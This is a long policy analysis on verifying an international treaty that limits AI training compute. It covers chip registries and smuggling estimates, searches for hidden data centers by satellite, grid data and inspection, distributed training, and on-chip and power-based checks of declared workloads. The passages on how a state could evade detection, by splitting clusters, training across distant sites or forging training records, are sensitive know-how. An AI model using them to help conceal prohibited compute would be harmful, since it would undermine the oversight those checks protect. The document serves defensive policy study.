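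The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make checks compulsory for American AI chips abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Any one of about four mechanisms would be enough, including timed signals and "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move things before they arrive.

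The chip industry has disagreed about whether the act is workable. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately, though not in writing, that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

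On December 3, Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for adding the chip bills to the annual defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, citing Politico). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8. The bill includes the Chip Security Act, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

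The act would be a useful trial for a treaty, but it would leave many chips uncounted because it does not cover those that stay in the United States or those that Chinese companies design. The results would go to American officials, and the operator CSET proposes is a third party certified by BIS. China is unlikely to accept either as a neutral inspector.

### Sampling the list and recording destruction

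Inspectors can test a list of chips by checking a random sample. If 1% of the listed chips are missing and inspectors ask to see 300 picked at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the list. To detect a shortfall of 0.15%, the equivalent of a single forbidden run, they would need to check about 2,000 chips out of 22 million.

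This arithmetic assumes that the inspectors choose the chips, arrive before the owner can rearrange anything, and can match each chip to its entry. They may have to open servers, which interrupts service to customers. A video tour would be less disruptive, but IAPS considers it easier to fake, including with AI-generated footage. A single missing chip may be a clerical error, and inspectors would need a larger sample to estimate how many chips are missing.

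Sampling and timed signals can check only the chips on the list, so the search for undeclared chips depends on sales records, factory counts and evidence of smuggling.

Chips also leave the stock when they break or become obsolete. If owners retired 5% of 22 million chips in a year and inspectors took their word for it, 1.1 million chips would drop out of the count, enough for 34 of the 90-day runs. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors watched the other side destroy its missiles. An AI treaty could require the same for chips. An inspector would confirm each chip's identity, see it crushed and close its entry in the registry. This fails if the owner presents a worthless part in place of a working chip, so inspectors would have to test a sample first. A broken chip can't sign a message to prove its identity, so inspectors would have to rely on its physical markings.

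### Chips already lost to sight

Smuggling shows how well the present system tracks chips that someone has a strong reason to hide. C4ADS (2026), a research organization that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China by routes that include university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia.

The best-known estimates of the total are these:

| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents smuggled to China | 90% range | 90-day runs of 10²⁶ FLOP |
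|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 | 3 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 14 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 20 |

The last column uses the central estimates. Epoch AI's 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

Epoch AI estimated its figure in two ways. It added up the diverted or missing chips in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also multiplied the number of sellers on China's gray market by their likely sales. The medians were close, at about 530,000 and 700,000, but neither method establishes how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that the authorities and journalists detect between 10% and 80% of it, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection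 rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The three estimates are also not independent, because ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI reused some of CNAS's assumptions about the gray market.

The largest prosecution concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. The US Justice Department accuses several employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to a company that passed them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that these servers held about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, enough for four of the 90-day runs. The indictment alleges that the brokers sent most of the servers to China, but it explicitly places only $510 million worth there. These allegations have not been proven in court.

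Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that smuggling happens. He expressed regret to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 and said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). Neither article reports a number from Huang, so his testimony doesn't narrow the estimates.

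American officials don't know where these chips are, but a Chinese government that wanted to comply with a treaty could probably find many of them, because their owners know and selling them isn't a crime inside China. It would then have to declare hundreds of thousands of chips that the United States regards as contraband. A treaty might need an amnesty for past smuggling, because without one China would have a reason to file a false declaration from the start.

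### Chips that the count might leave out

Chinese production is the largest remaining gap. Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had legally imported or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. TSMC's and Nvidia's records don't cover the chips made in Chinese factories, and Wasil and colleagues note that a country can avoid appearing in customs data by making chips locally. China would have to admit inspectors to its factories and give its own chips keys that the United States trusts. Otherwise, the count would become less accurate every year as Chinese output grew.

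Older chips are a smaller problem, but a difficult one to fix, because owners bought many of them before anyone planned to track them, and some owners have since resold theirs. An A100, the model before the H100, counts as about 0.32 of an H100 in Epoch AI's data, so the 90-day run would take about 100,000 A100s. Inspectors could register those still in large data centers, but they would have to look for the rest through resale records and wait for them to wear out.

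A treaty would have to settle whether consumer graphics cards count as AI chips. Scher and Thiergart expect it to draw a line between AI chips and others, as US export controls do. Millions of people own consumer cards, and inspectors could not register them all. If a card did a sixth of an H100's arithmetic, the 90-day run would need more than 190,000 cards, even before allowing for their smaller memory and lack of the fast connections that data center chips have. Buying and powering that many would be hard to conceal. A treaty with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore exempt consumer cards at little risk, but one that restricted groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents, as MIRI's draft does, could not.

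## Finding undeclared data centers

A state that left 32,000 H100s off its declaration would still have to house, power and cool them. If chips are unaccounted for, inspectors can therefore search for the buildings that house them. Nuclear inspectors did not search for undeclared sites in Iraq in the 1980s, and the IAEA changed how it works after learning what they had missed.

### Iraq before 1991

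Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA safeguards. Inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, the research center near Baghdad that housed Iraq's declared reactors and fuel, and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile Iraq was working on a bomb in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at sites it had never declared.

Inspectors learned the extent of Iraq's nuclear program only after the Gulf War of 1991, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider rights of access. Iraq had built a large plant at Tarmiya to enrich uranium with electromagnets, an inefficient method that the United States had dropped after the Second World War. Foreign intelligence agencies had not recognized the plant's purpose. Inspectors under an AI treaty could make a similar mistake if they looked only for buildings that resemble a modern commercial data center.

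Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA's board approved in 1997. States that adopt it declare more, including fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors may visit places beyond the declared nuclear facilities at short notice and take environmental samples. Sampling works because enrichment leaves microscopic uranium particles on walls and equipment, and these particles are very hard to clean away. AI chips leave no comparable trace. After an owner has removed them, heavy power cables and cooling pipes may suggest that a hall was a data center, but they don't show what the chips computed. Inspectors for an AI treaty would therefore have to find a site while someone is building or running it.

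### What a 45-megawatt site looks like from above

An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the server, the cooling and the power losses is included. The 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore need

32,000 × 1.4 kW ≈ 45 megawatts (MW).

The power figure depends on the equipment. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, allows more for cooling, which would bring the total to 51 MW. By the study's figures, Nvidia's efficient liquid-cooled servers could do the same work with about 30 MW.

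The hidden site's 45 MW would supply about 37,000 average American homes, at 1.2 kilowatts each, but it is small compared with the largest AI sites. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, is on the scale of a gigawatt (1,000 MW), and *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese campus planned for up to 800 MW. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracks more than 1,000 data centers in China with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts. The hidden site would add 0.2% to that total, while published estimates of the total differ by a factor of 15.

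Analysts who search satellite images look mainly for cooling equipment, which reveals large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU* that ten thousand H100s fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters but give off some 10 MW of heat, which requires large cooling towers or chillers. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of cooling towers is unusual.

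Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW. They base this on a single open-source classifier, which recognized every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. Infrared images could help detect a building whose cooling equipment is out of sight, because chips turn electricity into heat. Wasil and colleagues call this method particularly promising, but warn that an operator might put the site underground or release the heat into a large body of water.

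Satellites have more chances to spot a data center while it is being built. Gigawatt-scale AI sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). A smaller site can go up faster. The developer of the 800 MW campus finished its first 120 MW within a year. The zone around that campus had 22 data center projects under way at once, according to a local report that Tan and colleagues cite, so one more would not look suspicious in an image. A declaration makes undeclared sites easier to find because inspectors can compare the images with a list of declared sites and ask about any building that is not on it.

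### What outsiders learned about Horinger

A study of a Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows how much outsiders can infer without entering a building. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used commercial satellite images and public documents. They worked in four steps:

1. **Which buildings hold AI chips?** The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Those in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so they probably don't house powerful AI servers. That left four buildings.
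2. **How much power can they use?** From the type, size and number of the cooling units, Cottier and Bye estimated that the four buildings could supply 286 MW to computing equipment.
3. **Are they running?** One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, fans had colored "ghosts", which appear when the blades move between exposures. Three buildings were running, and the fourth was due to start by December.
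4. **Which chips are inside?** The images can't answer this. Cottier and Bye took estimates of Huawei's sales over time, assumed four months between sale and use, and arrived at about 113,000 Huawei chips.

Those chips have the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, has about 14 times as much.

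The study is good evidence that outsiders can find a large site and tell whether it is running, but weaker evidence that they can measure its computing capacity. The range is 105,000 H100-equivalents wide, enough for three forbidden 90-day runs, so an inspector could not use such an estimate to tell whether a declaration was short by 32,000 chips. Epoch AI, which published the study, has said that true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice its model's estimate, according to 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*. Horinger was also easy to find because Huawei's own documents describe its equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the sites Epoch AI had located in its broader catalog held only 15% of the 20.2 million AI chips it counted worldwide, though it was looking only for large sites.

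Judging by Horinger, Chinese chips would be harder to hide than American ones. If the three running buildings there have three quarters of the capacity, they have about 2.6 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent before cooling. A 90-day run on such chips would need roughly 85 megawatts.

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), recommends satellite images as an independent check on permits and company statements, and as one of several methods for future AI agreements. Baker and colleagues also treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

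### The same chips in smaller buildings

A violator could avoid building one 45 MW site. If the 32,000 chips are divided equally, each building becomes less conspicuous:

| Number of sites | H100s at each | Power at each | What satellite images might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 45 MW | Cooling towers out of proportion to the building |
| 4 | 8,000 | 11 MW | Much the same, but near the limit of the method |
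| 32 | 1,000 | 1.4 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 320 | 100 | 140 kW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 2,000 | 16 | 22 kW | Nothing distinctive |

Running the computation more slowly also makes a site harder to detect. About 4,000 H100s could do the same computation in two years on 5.6 MW, which puts a single site below the size that satellites reliably detect. But a rival who starts later with better chips and methods may finish first. Parshall estimates that under a strict treaty, which would slow such improvements, a run of up to about two years would still be worth starting. At the present pace of progress, the limit would be 4.5 months.

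These sizes apply only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the larger size difficult to conceal. They also say there is little research on deliberate concealment.

### Reading the electricity grid

Small sites still have an unusual pattern of electricity use. A cluster that trains a model runs near its peak load around the clock, whereas a typical business's average load is about half its peak because it uses much more electricity by day than by night. Among 796 larger buildings with published meter data, Parshall found only six whose average load was above 90% of the peak in a typical month.

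MIRI's draft treaty and its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unregistered. Parshall estimates that 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, which is as much as 20 homes. Even a cluster this small would stand out if it had its own electricity meter.

Utilities have already found hidden loads of this size. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. The utility BC Hydro located the losses by comparing the electricity entering its local lines with the amount its customers' meters recorded. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts. BC Hydro cut the theft by more than 80%.

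A cluster that shares a meter with a large factory is harder to find. Parshall assumes that an inspector would notice the extra load only if it exceeded a fifth of the factory's own. About fifty American industrial sites, including refineries, steel mills and chemical plants, use enough power to mask 20,000 H100s drawing 32 MW. Even fewer could mask the 45 MW run, which would need a site that uses 225 MW on average. Fewer than a thousand sites could mask 2,048 chips, but about 235,000 could mask 16.

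Cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of electricity around the clock, so constant heavy use doesn't prove that a site runs AI. American officials have identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. A treaty would need declarations from cryptocurrency miners and ordinary data centers too, so that inspectors could rule them out.

The larger limitation is access to the data. Parshall's results apply to a country whose authorities trust the meters and want to find the cluster, and they exclude off-grid sites that generate their own power. If the inspected state is the violator, it can influence the utility and the records. To get around this, Wasil and colleagues mention obtaining grid data by espionage or placing measuring devices on the grid. They class both as national technical means, which don't depend on the inspected state's approval.

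### Purchases, money and people

Anyone who builds a data center has to buy servers, transformers and cooling equipment, and the sellers keep records. Inspectors could look for deliveries that don't match any declared site. Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing customs data with the known needs of declared sites and requiring banks to flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware.

Sales records can also help estimate the maximum size of a hidden site. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips it counted to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, who expect that further work could leave only about a million untraced. A hidden cluster could then contain at most about a million chips, but a million H100s could still do 31 of the forbidden 90-day runs at once. Smuggled chips would be among the hardest to trace.

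Evidence from suppliers is strongest when a project needs something rare. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a data center on the seabed would be much harder to detect after construction, but that few companies make the pressure vessels and few ships lay the power cables. Supplier evidence is weaker for a cluster in an ordinary warehouse, which could use the same chillers as a supermarket.

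Intelligence agencies can start by looking for people instead of equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that they identify the individuals and organizations most likely to do forbidden work, as agencies have done when searching for secret weapons programs. They could then investigate them through informants, intercepted communications, and financial records of chip rentals or hiring. Baker and colleagues count intelligence as one of six layers that could each support a finding of compliance, but they say its effectiveness is unclear and that third parties would struggle to check it.

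Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and British agencies judged that the country again had illegal weapons, but the teams that searched it afterwards found no stockpiles. A government that accuses a rival of hiding a data center will therefore need evidence that others can examine, such as a photograph, a shipping record or an employee's testimony.

### Training across distant sites

Dividing chips among several sites helps a violator only if the sites can train one model together. In ordinary training, the chips exchange corrections after every step, which requires very fast connections and usually a single building. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced DiLoCo, a method that needs much less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes, update their copies and continue.

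*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes how the method has improved. A 2025 version lets the sites keep training while they exchange updates, and a 2026 version tolerates failed hardware and a mix of chips. In theory, such methods can work with less than 100 megabits per second, the speed of a home internet connection. Connections in modern data centers are thousands of times faster.

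The method has also worked at a substantial scale. Developers used it to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that appeared in 2026. The chips spent 94.5% of their time computing, so slow communication caused little delay. The model is still far smaller than Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights.

Training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. The separate copies of the model diverge, and averaging their changes gives a worse update than a single cluster would have made. In Rahman's simulations, this effect alone left between 15% and 90% of the computation useful. Each site must usually also hold the entire model in its chips' memory, so small sites can train only small models, which need more computation to reach the same quality.

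Rahman calculated the cheapest way to exceed various training compute totals in two years, using sites with home-speed connections and no more than 16 H100-equivalents each. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in MIRI's draft treaty, would take two sites and $1.6 million of hardware. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would take 34 sites and $31 million. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 4,700 sites and $3.8 billion, and the model would only be as good as one that a single data center could train with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

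The result for 10²⁶ FLOP is very uncertain. Parshall modified Rahman's simulator, assumed connections ten times as fast, and found that between about 125 and 300 small sites would be enough. No one has tested the method at that scale, and estimates of what evasion would take differ by a factor of at least 15. In both analyses, small sites could exceed a low threshold cheaply.

Epoch AI studied a different use of distant sites, in work that Rahman also summarizes. It concluded that a developer could use 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable to link 23 large data centers with a combined power of 10 gigawatts. This would help a company that can't get enough electricity in one place, but it would hardly help anyone hide data centers, because each would draw over 400 megawatts on average and be easy to see in satellite images.

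To block distributed training, MIRI's draft treats chips as one cluster if their connection exceeds 25 gigabits per second. MIRI chose that speed because it is slower than the links between AI servers but faster than almost any internet connection outside data centers. DiLoCo needs far less bandwidth, so the limit does little to stop it. Rahman recommends that states also require registration of any cluster with more than a certain amount of chip memory. In Parshall's calculations, a memory limit makes a modest difference for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but at 10²⁷ FLOP it raises the number of small sites needed from about 1,300 to nearly 34,000.

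Ansari expects evasion to get easier and thinks that frontier training could become harder to detect by physical signs within a decade. He also cites Milton Mueller, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing and that governing it would take unrealistic control over computers in general. Mueller's objection is strong against a treaty that relies on finding buildings, but weaker against one that tracks chips from the factory to wherever they end up.

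### Inspecting suspect sites

Images, meter data and sales records can identify a suspicious building, but usually someone has to go inside to confirm whether it is a data center. Wasil and colleagues point to the challenge inspections of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which a state can request on short notice when it suspects a breach. Inspections under an AI treaty could use managed access, which limits what inspectors see. At a refinery, for example, inspectors would need to follow the power and cooling lines to check whether they served a hall of chips, but they wouldn't need to see how the refinery makes its products.

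Inspectors can also choose sites at random. In Parshall's calculation, a covert run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 130 clusters of 16 chips, hidden among 235,000 possible hosts in the United States. About 2,650 inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of the clusters within two years. The American workplace safety agency, OSHA, conducts about 30,000 inspections a year. For comparison with the 95% figure, the target in IAEA modeling standards is a probability of about 90% of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025).

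If inspectors made 2,650 visits a year, the network would have an even chance of staying hidden for a little under six months. Finishing the run sooner wouldn't help it avoid detection, because a faster run needs proportionally more sites. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only 13 clusters, so at the same rate of inspection it would have an even chance of staying hidden for almost five years. To have a 95% chance of finding it within two years, inspectors would need to make about 24,000 visits a year.

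These figures assume that inspectors always recognize a cluster when they visit its host, and that clusters hide only at sites of about the right size. If small clusters can also hide at very large sites, the 10²⁶ FLOP case requires about 6,700 inspections a year. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out tips. Each cluster would need a technician about once a year, as well as electricians and other workers, and any of them might report it.

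OSHA's inspectors work for the government of the country they inspect. Rival states have let each other make far fewer inspections. New START, the last US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed 18 a year. At that rate, random inspections would take about 70 years to have an even chance of finding one of the 130 clusters. Foreign inspectors would therefore have to save their visits for sites that other evidence had already made suspicious, and the inspected state's own officials would have to carry out the mass inspections. If that state were running the covert project, it could direct its officials away from the hidden sites.

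## Checking what a declared data center is computing

An inspector at a declared data center can count the chips and read the power meters but can't see what the chips are computing. The same chips could answer customers' questions, train a prohibited model and run a weather forecast, all in one day. Even two training runs can look identical from outside. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a model for public benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in their code and data.

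The operator could show what the data center is computing by handing over its code, data and model weights, but these are its most valuable secrets. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to have equipment process this material and give the inspector only a short result, such as a pass or a fail.

The operator of the 10,000-H100 site discussed earlier declared 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the year, out of a possible 1.3 × 10²⁶. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to check whether the chips did that work and whether they did anything else: security features inside the chips, devices that record the traffic between them, and power sensors combined with partial re-running of the reported work.

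### Sorting jobs by their outward signs

A less demanding method can help inspectors decide where to look first. Training and inference use power, memory and network connections in different patterns, which software classifiers can learn to recognize. Ansari reports that such classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. That is accurate enough for screening but not for an accusation. If the error rate were the same for lawful and unlawful jobs, a classifier that examined 1,000 lawful jobs would wrongly flag about 50.

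The 95% figure also comes from operators who weren't trying to hide anything. According to Ansari, as of April 2026 nobody had systematically tested classifiers on training disguised as other work. Researchers have since started to collect the necessary data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which uses measurements of the electric current feeding an Nvidia H200, cites recordings in which training is hidden within declared inference. Those recordings come from an instrumented chip, so they can't show how well the method would work in a hall with thousands of chips.

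A classifier that perfectly distinguished training from inference could support a rule that a certain site may do inference but no training. It still couldn't tell a permitted training run from a prohibited one, because both are training.

### Security features on the chip

The first approach makes the chip report on itself. It relies mainly on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. Baker and colleagues outline how that software could document each job:

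1. The developer states whether the job is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will be.
2. The approved software compares this statement with the code and data that the chip actually processes.
3. The chip signs a certificate that links the resulting model or output to the code and data behind it.
4. The chip keeps a protected count of its certificates, so that the operator can't quietly delete one.

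A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without showing it to each other. An inspector could use it to test a model without seeing the weights or showing the developer the test questions. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this for safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. That pilot involved a cooperative company, but under a treaty the feature would need to withstand attacks by a government.

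The inspector has to trust whoever designed and made the chip. Under a US-China treaty, China would depend on certificates from Nvidia chips and the United States on certificates from Huawei chips. Inspectors could reduce this dependence by taking apart a random sample of chips layer by layer and comparing them with the agreed design under an electron microscope. The operator also has to trust that the approved software won't leak the operator's secrets.

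Such features have a mixed record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's such technologies. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after selling the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari worries less about a government tampering with chips one at a time, since it would have to alter thousands, than about someone building a secret weakness into a whole production run.

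Frontier training uses thousands of chips at once, but the Confidential Computing that Ansari reviewed did not yet cover jobs spread over several AI chips. The approved software would also have to detect a model's weights when the developer has disguised them, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

The H100 already has counters that track how many operations it performs. Nvidia built them for finding faults, and software can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat. A stronger design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-resistant enclosure, between the AI chip and the outside world. This processor would have access to all of the chip's instructions and data, but engineers don't yet know how much it would slow the chip down.

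### Recording the traffic between chips

The second approach puts the checking equipment outside the AI chips. Chips working on the same job constantly exchange data, and a device called a network tap can copy part of that traffic. The parties can add taps to chips they already own and keep them simple enough for both sides to examine.

A connection between servers can carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap can keep only a random sample of the data. A tap between servers is easier to install than one between chips, but it misses everything that the chips inside one server send each other. Tapping the connections between individual chips would reveal more, but these connections are about ten times as fast. They are also often proprietary or built into the same package as the chip, and manufacturers would have to redesign them.

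*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checking. The design is only schematic, so the device still has to be built and tested against attacks.

The operator may fear that a tap is being used to spy, and the inspector may fear that the operator has altered it. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use one open design with no internet connection. The operator could take apart a random sample of the devices, and the inspector could seal the others and check the seals. If the traffic is encrypted, the operator would have to release the key to the equipment that analyzes the traffic, but not to the inspector.

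The main unsolved problem is how to prove from samples of traffic that the cluster ran the declared program and nothing else. Inspectors would also have to make sure that no cable bypasses the taps.

### Measuring power and accounting for chip time

The third approach gathers the least revealing information. Sensors record how much power the chips draw, and perhaps their temperature and electromagnetic emissions. Even these readings need limits on detail, because an attacker can use very detailed power measurements to infer data inside a secure processor. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors read the sensors on site while the operator watches.

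The purpose of the sensors is to check whether the declared work fills all of the chips' time. One way to do this uses the following formula:

chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × efficiency)

Efficiency here means the share of its peak rate that a chip achieves. The 10,000 H100s were available for 87.6 million chip-hours in the year, and each has a peak of 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour. At 40% efficiency, the declared work explains

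9.5 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4) ≈ 66 million chip-hours.

That leaves almost 22 million, as much as the whole site working for 90 days. The gap would again disappear at 30% efficiency.

The result therefore depends on the chips' efficiency, which the inspector can't read from a meter. It ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job and the quality of the software. If the inspector assumes too high a figure, an honest but inefficient operator will look guilty, and if the figure is too low, a cheat can hide undeclared work. Baker and colleagues propose calculating the best efficiency that the declared job could realistically reach and offering honest operators technical help to reach it.

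Inspectors could instead estimate the number of operations from the energy used. But the energy per operation varies with the type of arithmetic, the use of memory, the clock speed and the temperature. The speed of Meta's Llama 3 training run varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. Leaving 2% of the example site's computation unexplained for a year would miss about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is small compared with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but more than twice the cap in MIRI's draft treaty.

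A third option is to compare the detailed pattern of power use with the pattern the declared job should produce. It is unclear whether a developer could keep the same pattern while finishing the job in fewer chip-hours, and so free chips for undeclared work.

Weather models and other scientific work complicate every version of the accounting. Shavit found no simple way to tell whether a chip is training a model or simulating the climate, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt from monitoring at first, so the inspector could vouch only for the rest. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such work to ordinary processors, or showing the inspector the code when it isn't secret. They add that a large AI company that claimed to spend $1 billion on weather simulation would be suspicious in any case.

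### Re-running parts of a training run

Sensors can show that chips were busy, but not that they did the reported work. To check that, an inspector can repeat some of it. Repeating a whole frontier run would cost as much as the original, so Shavit proposed repeating a few pieces chosen at random:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, built-in software pauses a chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. It then stores a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the copy changes.
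2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run: the data in order, the settings, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints. It gives the inspector hashes of these files, which commit it to one version without revealing the contents.
3. The inspector picks chips at random, reads the stored hashes and asks for the transcripts that explain them.
4. The developer loads the transcripts onto a cluster that both sides trust. There, the inspector picks pairs of neighboring checkpoints and repeats only the training between them.
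5. The inspector compares the result, W′, with the reported checkpoint, W, and accepts it if the distance between them, ‖W − W′‖, is below a small limit ε.

The inspector can't demand an exact match, because tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic can make two correct runs of the same computation give different results. But if the allowed difference, ε, is too large, a false record could pass.

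The trusted cluster protects both sides. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the inspector supplies and guards the machines that receive the developer's files. The inspected state controls everything that leaves the building, which is limited to a few agreed results.

Shavit estimated how many inspectors this would take in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to examine 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector handled 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors would be enough, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The 10 million chips would equal 30 million H100s, compared with an actual stock of about 22 million at the end of 2025. But the estimate assumes that every chip records its weights, which today's chips don't do. It also guarantees detection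 only for runs of at least twice the limit, since a snapshot taken before a run crosses the limit doesn't show a violation.

Baker and colleagues would re-run computations and also use power sensors, which avoids relying on the chip's own software. But nothing would then tie a transcript to a particular chip.

### How many pieces to check

Suppose that a developer reports a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP and divides it into 10,000 segments of about 13 minutes each. Some of the segments are false: the chips never did that work and spent the time on a secret project. The arithmetic is the same as for sampling a list of chips. If a share *f* of the segments is false and the inspector re-runs *n* of them, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

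1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| False segments | Computation freed | 10 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| One in 10,000 | 10²² FLOP | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

Ten checks would almost certainly expose the large deception while repeating only a thousandth of the run. A hundred checks would take a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s about 29 days and would still miss the 1% deception more than a third of the time. Whether that miss rate is acceptable depends on the treaty, because the freed 10²⁴ FLOP is a hundredth of a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold but would use up the whole allowance in MIRI's draft.

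The table assumes that a false segment always fails when the inspector repeats it, and that the developer committed to its records before learning which segments the inspector would choose. The table also shows why sampling can't catch every kind of false record. If a developer presents pieces of two runs as one, only the segment where they join is false. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend testing every segment in ways that take little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights, in addition to re-running a few segments, which takes much more.

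Storing the checkpoints adds to the cost. For a model with a trillion weights, 10,000 checkpoints would take up 20,000 terabytes, and many training methods require saving additional numbers. The developer could save fewer checkpoints, but each re-run would take longer.

### Records of a run that never happened

Re-running shows that the reported steps lead to the reported result, but not that the developer took those steps, since the developer might have constructed the record afterwards. In the simplest case Shavit considers, a developer claims that the numbers found on a chip are just the random starting weights of a model it hasn't trained yet.

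Inspectors can rule out this excuse by requiring developers to draw the starting weights from a known random number generator. They can also ask for the data and settings before training begins, when the developer can't yet know what the weights will be at a snapshot. Testing whether the model learned from the reported data would make forgery even harder. But Baker and colleagues warn that the code could be deceptive, for example by copying in finished results while appearing to calculate them.

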